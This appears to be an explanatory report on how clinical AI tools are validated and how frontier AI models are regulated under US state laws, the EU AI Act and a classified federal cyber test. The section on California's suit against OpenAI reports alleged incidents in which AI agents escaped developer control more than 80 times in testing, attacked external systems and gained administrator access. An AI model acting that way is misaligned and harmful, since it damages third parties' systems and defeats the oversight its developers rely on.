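Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health chatbots may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do. The case for some outside check is strong, because a disclaimer that a product isn't for diagnosis doesn't stop people from using it to decide whether to go to hospital. But the dispute over answer formats shows how hard it would be to write a fair test. A regulator that used only one answer format could approve or reject a product largely because of that choice.

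### Why a research score doesn't carry over to a product

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic AI system that asks questions and orders tests before it settles on an answer. On very hard simulated cases taken from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reports that on more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

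A hospital manager has several reasons to doubt that an assistant built on the same kind of model will be right about 80% of the time. The study tested one particular system with its own way of choosing questions and tests, which a product running the same model may lack. Each simulated case also had a known answer, and the system could get the information it asked for. On a ward, a patient may forget to mention a drug, a blood sample may go missing, and the doctor may have only six minutes.

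Published case reports also tend to feature unusual diseases. A system that looks hard for rare diagnoses may do very well on these cases but order too many tests for people with ordinary headaches. The comparison with physicians doesn't measure how well a doctor does with the system's help, which is how most hospitals would use it. A doctor may reject the system's correct answers or accept its wrong ones.

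Konrad and colleagues argue that institutions should authorise AI systems only for specific uses, because performance varies so much between tasks. They cite a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer on one complex task. A hospital therefore can't assume that a system that writes good discharge letters will also be good at checking drug doses.

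### A local validation, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an alert for a serious condition works on its own patients. It mainly wants to know the alert's sensitivity, which is the share of patients with the condition whom the alert flags. The supplier says this is 90%.

1. Write down what counts as a case and what counts as a timely alert. An alert that arrives after the doctor has started treatment shouldn't count as a success.
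2. Run the tool silently, so that it records its alerts without showing them to staff. Otherwise the alerts will change the treatment, and perhaps the outcome that the hospital wants to compare them with.
3. Find out who really had the condition, including among patients the tool didn't flag. A hospital that reviews only the alerts can learn how many were false, but it can't learn how many cases the tool missed.
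4. Divide the number of flagged cases by the number of all true cases.

To get an estimate within five percentage points either way at the usual 95% confidence level, the hospital needs n true cases, where 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/n) = 0.05. This gives an n of about 138. If 5% of patients have the condition, the hospital would need to include about 2,800 patients to find that many cases, which would take about 70 days at 40 patients a day.

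Rarer conditions take much longer. At a prevalence of 1%, the hospital would need about 13,800 patients and almost a year. Reviewing 2,800 records at five minutes each would also take staff 233 hours, or nearly six weeks of full-time work. Diagnosis codes can reduce this time by pointing reviewers to likely cases, but the hospital would still have to check a sample of the other records for cases that the codes missed.

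The same data would show how many false alarms to expect. Among 2,800 patients, about 140 would have the condition and 2,660 would not. If the tool catches 90% of the cases and gives no alert for 90% of the other patients, it produces 126 correct alerts and 266 false ones. Only about a third of its alerts would be right, even though both accuracy figures are 90%. Whether this is acceptable depends on the condition and on what staff have to do after an alert.

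A good overall result can also hide poor performance for some patients. If 15% of the patients need an interpreter, the study will include only about 21 true cases from that group, and the margin of error for them will be about 13 percentage points. The hospital could continue the study until it has enough of these cases, or at least avoid stating that the tool works equally well for everyone.

Hospitals with good historical records can test a tool faster by running it on last year's patients, as Wong and colleagues did with Epic's scores. Once someone has confirmed the cases, they can finish in days. The supplier has to allow this, and the records given to the tool must contain only information that would have been available at the time.

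### When the model changes during the test

GPT-6.2 Astra was released 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A hospital that began a 70-day study of GPT-6 Astra on its release date would have had five days to use the results before the successor arrived. The hospital may be able to keep the older version for a while, but not if a vendor replaces it without notice.

If the model changes halfway through, the hospital has two smaller studies instead of one. Each covers about 70 true cases, so the margin of error grows from 5 percentage points to 7. Combining them would average the current model's results with those of a model no longer in use.

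Showing that an update made the tool worse is even harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the hospital would need about 200 true cases with each version. In the example above, that means 4,000 patients and 100 days per version. Over those 100 days, the worse version would miss about 20 more patients than the old one.

A better approach is to keep the confirmed cases from the first study, along with a sample of patients who didn't have the condition, and run every new version on them before it goes live. Using the same patients each time makes differences between versions easier to detect. This can take an afternoon, though the hospital needs a secure copy of the data and a way to test the new version in advance. The hospital should add recent patients from time to time, since treatment and record-keeping change. It shouldn't give the vendor the answers,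 because the vendor might tune the tool to them.

The maker of a medical device generally needs new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already approved the change as part of a written plan. A hospital can ask whether its device has such a plan and what the plan allows, but general chatbots have no equivalent.

### What to put in the contract

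Once the federal label is gone, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the information it contained in their purchase agreements, and to ask for it again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this. The contract can also require the vendor to give notice of a new model, allow time to test it, and let the hospital keep the old version if the new one fails.

Konrad and colleagues suggest six conditions for any high-stakes use of AI: a defined use, independent checks, monitoring, a named party who is accountable, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Under their scheme, a strong result on one condition can't make up for the absence of another. Hospitals may overlook the last condition most easily. Agreeing in advance to switch a tool off if its sensitivity falls below 80%, for example, is simpler than arguing about it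 once the whole ward relies on the tool.

Everyday records can reveal problems between formal tests. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. So of every 38 requests the AI didn't approve, clinicians approved 22. The AI may have been right to pass uncertain cases to a human, so those 22 weren't necessarily errors. But measuring how much the human review mattered requires a record of both decisions. The public learned of these figures because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued for the records.

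A hospital can keep the same kind of record for its own tools, noting each alert, what the clinician did and what happened to the patient. If clinicians ignore a rising share of alerts, the hospital has a reason to re-examine the tool, although staff could also be tired of alerts.

### Small practices and shared validation

A small practice can't do most of this. If it sees 20 patients a day and 1% of them have the condition, it would need 690 working days, or nearly three years, to find 138 cases. It probably has no statistician, and its supplier has little reason to negotiate a special contract. Small practices have the most to lose from the end of the federal label, which gave them the same information as large hospitals without bargaining.

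Ten such practices together could collect the cases in 69 working days. They would have to agree on definitions, confirm diagnoses in the same way and share their results with no more patient data than necessary. Shah and colleagues (2024), in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, proposed a larger version, in which specialised laboratories would test tools for many buyers. This would spare each practice the cost of designing its own study. But it would matter who pays the laboratory, because one that depends on fees from suppliers may hesitate to fail their products.

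Shared results can hide local failures. If a tool catches 93% of cases at nine practices and 60% at the tenth, the average is still about 90%. The tenth practice has only 14 cases of its own, so if the tool's true sensitivity were 90%, the margin of error there would be about 16 points. A result of 60% would be a strong warning, but 80% could easily be chance. A practice that joins a shared scheme can reduce the risk of missing a local failure by comparing its patients with those in the study and reviewing a few dozen of its own records, especially those of patients the tool didn't flag.

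Pooling also works only if every practice tests the same version with the same alert threshold and settings, so the scheme has to record these at each site.

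## What disclosure laws require, and who receives the information

A large hospital can require disclosure in a contract, but a small practice or a parent has to accept what the supplier offers. Legislatures can require disclosure on everyone's behalf. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers of the largest AI models to assess certain dangers and report on them. Some reports are public, and others go to officials in confidence. In all four places, the developer writes the first account of what its model can do, and the laws differ mainly in who may question that account.

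### Which models and which dangers

The three state laws follow one template. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, came first and took effect in January 2026. New York then replaced much of the original text of its RAISE Act with language similar to California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

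All three apply to "frontier models", which are those trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only a "large frontier developer" has the heaviest duties, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trained a frontier model but had little revenue would still have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but its report on a new model could cover only basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and leave out dangerous capabilities.

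The laws are about "catastrophic risk". As the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines it, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
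- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" exclude most of what worries parents and clinicians. The definition would not cover a chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in 60 households, or a triage tool that missed one emergency a week. Because of the condition about human oversight, a model that broke into a power company's computers by itself could qualify, but one that coached a person through the same break-in apparently would not. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold covers the skill in both cases.

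The table compares the state laws with the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
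| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they assess | Catastrophic risk, against their own thresholds | Same | Same | Systemic risk, including four risks named in the Code |
| Deadline for a report on a new model | On or before release | Same | Same | Under the Code, by release |
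| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives confidential material | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| What the public sees | The framework and summaries of assessments | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
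| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, anything the law requires | Same | Same | In public summaries, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can an outsider overrule the developer? | No | No | No | In part |

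All three states also give developers only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The American penalties don't increase with a company's revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer with the full set of duties, and 0.005% for a developer with revenue of $20 billion. The European maximum for the larger developer would be $600 million.

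### A framework the developer writes

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, including how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set the thresholds, choose the tests or specify how hard testers must try to draw out the model's best performance. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has slightly firmer wording. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while SB 53 requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each one.

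The developer must then follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. Developers' safety frameworks began as voluntary promises that companies could break without legal consequences. Making them enforceable gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to twenty named tests breaks the law if it runs only nineteen, but a violation would be hard to prove if it had committed only to "appropriate testing". The law partly discourages developers from weakening their frameworks later, because a developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change.

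When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. These requirements don't include the number of attempts, a human baseline or the score that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, to make claims easier to verify, but this doesn't help if the developer left out the baseline.

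The same duty applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. The framework must also cover how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial, so the company initially decides which updates need a report. The law may therefore require no new report when a clinician's vendor switches from one point release to the next.

All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely and reasonably concluded that its model fell short of a threshold wouldn't break this rule if that conclusion turned out to be wrong.

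### What goes to officials in confidence

Companies often use a model internally for weeks or months before they release it, and some models are never released. Internal use doesn't count as deployment, so it doesn't require a public report. Instead, a large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer sets the alternative schedule and informs the Office of Emergency Services, while in New York the state's office has to agree to it.

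OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how much can happen between quarterly summaries. In early August 2026, the company found that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, which it released on 3 September. If its last quarterly summary had gone to California officials on 1 July, the next would have been due on 1 October, four weeks after the release. OpenAI announced its finding promptly, but the quarterly rule alone would have allowed it to stay silent until the release.

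The public can't request the quarterly summaries or the reports of individual incidents, because all three states exempt them from public records laws. Each state office will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. California's is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Few companies train models this large, so the reports may have to be vague to keep readers from guessing which company each incident came from.

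Authorities can also learn about risks from employees. In California and Illinois, a developer may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the authorities that they reasonably believe the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

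The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law contains no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The objection is fair, because the Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives but has no power under SB 53 to test a model or replace a developer's finding with its own.

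New York has more room to strengthen its rules because its new office can make regulations. The office may consider requiring developers to publish more information about safety, such as what happened after an incident. New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but no information about what the model can do. The penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day.

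### Illinois's audits

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside check. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on what the auditor finds.

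The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes this as an audit of compliance with the law's section on frameworks and reports. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not have to test a model. The auditor should find out if the developer skipped a trial with novices that it promised in its framework. But if the framework didn't specify how many novices to include, the auditor may have no grounds to object to a trial with only six.

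The audit could still address capability indirectly. The auditor checks compliance with the section that bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who thought a company had ignored its own alarming test results could question the company's published conclusion. Because of the good-faith exception, the question would be whether that conclusion was reasonable, and the auditor could not change it.

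The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask to see the report, but what they see is also subject to redactions. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

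The law sets a date from which developers must hire auditors, but no deadline for finishing the audits. A company that hired its auditor in the spring of 2028 might not publish a report until late that year, or even 2029. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that amendments to the bill, requested by the state's emergency agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and a group called Secure AI, moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

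The same amendments clarified who may act as an auditor, after a critic complained in committee that the bill didn't exclude even his next-door neighbour. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certification. This is a reasonable worry about the first few audits, but the state would have waited a long time for finished standards, and requiring audits gives people a reason to write them.

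Who pays the auditor may matter more. Under SB 315, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for audits of their financial accounts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that Miles Brundage, whose institute AVERI endorsed the bill and tested Gemini without payment, has suggested pooled industry funding or a rule under which companies pay for auditors but don't select them. The bill includes neither. A developer that refused an audit would face a maximum penalty of $1 million for the first violation, which might be less of a burden than the audit itself.

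### Europe's power to look for itself

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power than any of the state laws does. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and adds duties for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act has no revenue threshold.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that line or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also put a model that used less computing power in the same category if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the line. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. None of the state laws lets a public body make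 a decision about a model's capability over the developer's objection. But the Commission decides only that a model is among the most capable. Its decision doesn't establish that the model can, for example, help a novice make a weapon, and it doesn't replace the developer's own finding on that point.

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice explains these duties in more detail, and its safety chapter requires signatories always to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The American definition doesn't include harmful manipulation, though the Code's category covers large-scale manipulation rather than a chatbot's influence on an individual teenager. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model explaining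 why they consider its risks acceptable, and the public may get a summary.

Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

The Code also requires signatories to use outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Signatories have to give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that is. It may mean current best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and they match these three standards to their own access levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3. On that reading, two companies could both comply even if one only lets evaluators ask the model questions and read its answers, while the other lets them examine its internal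 calculations. This matching is their proposal and doesn't bind the AI Office.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties. Its powers build on one another:

1. It can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance, and set a date for the answer. It can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply.
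2. If the information isn't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has to provide access through an API or other technical means, including source code.
3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, and can go as far as restricting the model, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.
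4. It can fine a developer that refuses access or ignores such a requirement.

The second power addresses the complaint that outsiders see only what a developer chooses to show them. Its wording seems broad enough to cover a version of a model without its safeguards, although a developer might contest that. If an evaluation contradicted a company's finding, the Office could act on its own result, even though the company's system card wouldn't automatically change. A company facing a recall would have to take that result seriously.

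It is unclear whether the AI Office has used these powers against a developer since August. The office can request information without announcing it, and the Act requires it to protect trade secrets, so a lack of public announcements wouldn't show that it hasn't used them.

The Office can set a deadline for a company's answer. The Act doesn't require the Office to test any models, and nobody can make it test a particular model by a given date. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

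### Federal opposition to the state laws

The American laws could still lose their force. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that New York legislated soon after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, and Skadden describes his administration's strong opposition to any state law that regulates developers. Such an order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law, but overriding the law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

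Federal opposition hadn't stopped the states by the summer of 2026, when Davis Wright Tremaine described the three laws as a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states. Bills pending in Congress could change this. Anyone relying on a state deadline, particularly one that starts in 2027 or 2028, should check closer to the date whether a federal statute or injunction has suspended it.

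SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. For example, if a company agreed by contract to keep the results of a classified government test secret, the contract could override the state's disclosure rules.

California, New York and Illinois can each also designate a federal standard, and a developer that follows it then counts as complying with state law. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits. Those audits would have to cover the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" as well as its compliance, which is more than Illinois's own audit rule requires.

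### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorneys general also have older powers that don't depend on any AI law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. His office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards.

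The suit is a good test of how much disclosure a state can compel once something has gone wrong. Bonta's office had served subpoenas, legally binding demands for evidence. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI answered with a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders about selected incidents. The complaint alleges that the company refused to detail all the incidents it knew of.

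The complaint states that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office, as part of the investigation, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It says the agents' other targets included databases of code that many applications depend on, public information websites, foreign government databases containing health information, and OpenAI's own infrastructure, where agents obtained administrator-level access.

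The count of 80 incidents is hard to interpret without the records behind it. The complaint's summary doesn't define a loss of control, so an agent that opened a forbidden web page might count the same as one that broke into a company. The summary also doesn't give the number of tests. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July exercise alone, so 80 incidents could be a tiny share of all its runs and still include several acts that would be serious crimes if a human committed them.

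At OpenAI's invitation, METR saw about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. A state with subpoenas got a few dozen redacted messages, according to the complaint. The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR had accepted OpenAI's conditions, while anything given to the state could become evidence against the company. That risk is also a reason to expect companies to be less candid with investigators who can punish them.

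Many of the 80 incidents may have fallen outside SB 53's reporting rule altogether. The law counts four things as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
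- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The complaint's opening account of the attacks mentions no deaths or injuries. If an agent broke into a company's servers and hurt nobody, the incident would have to qualify under the last item, and the agent's developer could argue that it hadn't deceived anyone or that the danger was far from catastrophic. The developer makes this judgement first, and the state may never hear of an incident that the developer decides not to report. A legislature that wanted to learn of every escape would have to drop the requirement of physical injury.

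One of the two older provisions cited in the complaint's caption is California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It fits the allegation that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control while ignoring signs that agents had escaped. Because the law covers unlawful practices, prosecutors can also use it to enforce duties created by other statutes. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum, but the total can be large if a court counts many violations.

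The other provision concerns public nuisance law, which lets a public authority ask a court to end a condition that harms the community, such as a factory polluting a river. According to the complaint, anyone with an internet-connected computer could be at risk from a future loss of control. Courts would have to decide whether an AI company's testing is a public nuisance, and OpenAI will probably dispute that it is.

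The complaint is one side's account, and much of it rests on what lawyers call information and belief. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported on the day of the announcement that the news site CyberScoop had asked OpenAI for comment, but the article included no reply. A company in OpenAI's position might object that complete incident logs would expose weaknesses in other organisations' systems, or that the subpoenas asked for too much. Some of that could be true, but it wouldn't explain why California should have to rely on blog posts for information those objections don't cover.

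The suit could eventually produce much more information. A judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath, and if the state wins, the court can impose conditions on how the company tests its models. But lawsuits like this often take years, and OpenAI releases successors to its models within months, so a 2028 ruling would concern its conduct around models that few people still used. The court would also be deciding whether OpenAI behaved lawfully, so it might hear a great deal of evidence about what the models could do without having to decide whether any of them had reached a capability level.

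### What a developer can be made to report

A state legislator may want to know whether a particular model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If the model is already on sale in California, the developer must have published a summary of its own assessment, which the legislator can read. If the developer uses the model only internally, the Office of Emergency Services may have a confidential summary, but the legislator has no general right to see it. These laws don't allow any state official to order a new test or make the developer apply a stricter threshold. In Illinois, an auditor will eventually be able to report whether the company followed its own procedure.

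A European official could learn more, since the AI Office can demand the underlying records and test the model. But the Act doesn't require the Office to do either, and it would have to find people able to run the test and finish by March.

None of the four regimes requires the developer to reach a firm conclusion either. A company can meet the reporting requirement by accurately summarising an inconclusive result, such as "We cannot rule it out." If its framework sets no time limit for resolving the question, the company can give the same answer about the next model.

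## The classified United States test for frontier models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to build a test of how good AI models are at cyberattacks. Under the order, a federal official can decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of this capability. No state official can make that decision for any capability. Because the government sets and applies the threshold, the test is the nearest thing the United States has to a capability determination from outside the company. But the threshold is secret, and developers choose whether to submit a model.

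### What the order sets up

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
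2. They set a threshold, and a model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
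5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The wording of the second step leaves some doubt whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models have reached it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as giving the director both jobs, and objects that no outside expert can then catch a mistake. Critics make the same complaint about OpenAI, though it does publish the wording of its thresholds.

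The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply. The full 30 days include 20 to 22 weekdays, just enough for the 20 business days that are appropriate for most evaluations under Europe's Code of Practice. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The 60-day deadline applied to building the process. The order sets no date by which the director must judge any particular model, and nobody has to announce the result. It also requires no safeguards for a model found to be covered. It expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It gives nobody a right enforceable against the government in court, so a citizen, a state or a rival company can't use it to make the NSA test a model.

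### How voluntary it is

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) recounts that the department used its power over exports, later let a few undisclosed organisations use Mythos again, and lifted the controls on 30 June. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It released the model generally on 9 July.

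*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these episodes made the scheme voluntary in name only, because every developer has now seen what can happen to a company that displeases the government. The think tank has long opposed this administration, but its argument is good. A company planning a large launch would take a serious risk by refusing a request for access.

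That pressure doesn't give the public a capability determination, though. Both episodes came before the agencies' deadline for finishing the benchmark. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline. It says that the evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision about Anthropic's models, and that the decision came out of a contest among people with access to the president.

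### The halt to CAISI's publications

CAISI was the part of the government most likely to tell the public what a model could do, but it had no duty to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, access to major new models but made no provision for public transparency. The public depended on CAISI to choose to publish and on the White House to allow it.

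According to Gizmodo, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order. The officials worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its results within the government.

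The centre still published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, a month after officials had told it to stop reporting. An attacker can learn far more about an open-weight model by downloading it than by reading a government report, and the administration's AI Action Plan had called for the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate. The GLM-5.2 assessment used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for comparison, so readers could also learn something about two American models.

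By 8 November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. That may be slightly too sweeping, because the centre later published work on GLM-5.3.

Between mid-August and mid-October, the centre also changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Under President Biden, the centre was called the AI Safety Institute. The White House removed one director in April after four days, his successor resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

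Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior staff will move there and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Some observers hope this will bring the centre more money and attention, while others fear officials will soften its findings to please the industry. The move is a bad sign for outsiders waiting for test results, because one of the new supervisors helped stop the reports.

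### A framework the public can't read

A separate document, the framework, contains the rules for volunteering a model. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time but wouldn't describe it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. An official replied that the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. The next day the White House went through the document with companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would get the details.

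The public's knowledge of the test comes from leaks. Nolan (2026) writes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. Companies were reportedly told to submit models that were nearly ready to launch. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments that log every access, and even the developer's own staff would have limited use of them.

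On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. It also asked for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws set up under the same order. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

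The first response came within two weeks and ran to 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything redacted. The pages showed little more than that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement between the two sides in September. The refusal is dated 30 October. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter:

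| Record | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, which the government cites as its record on legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security; the same law on sharing information; confidential business information |

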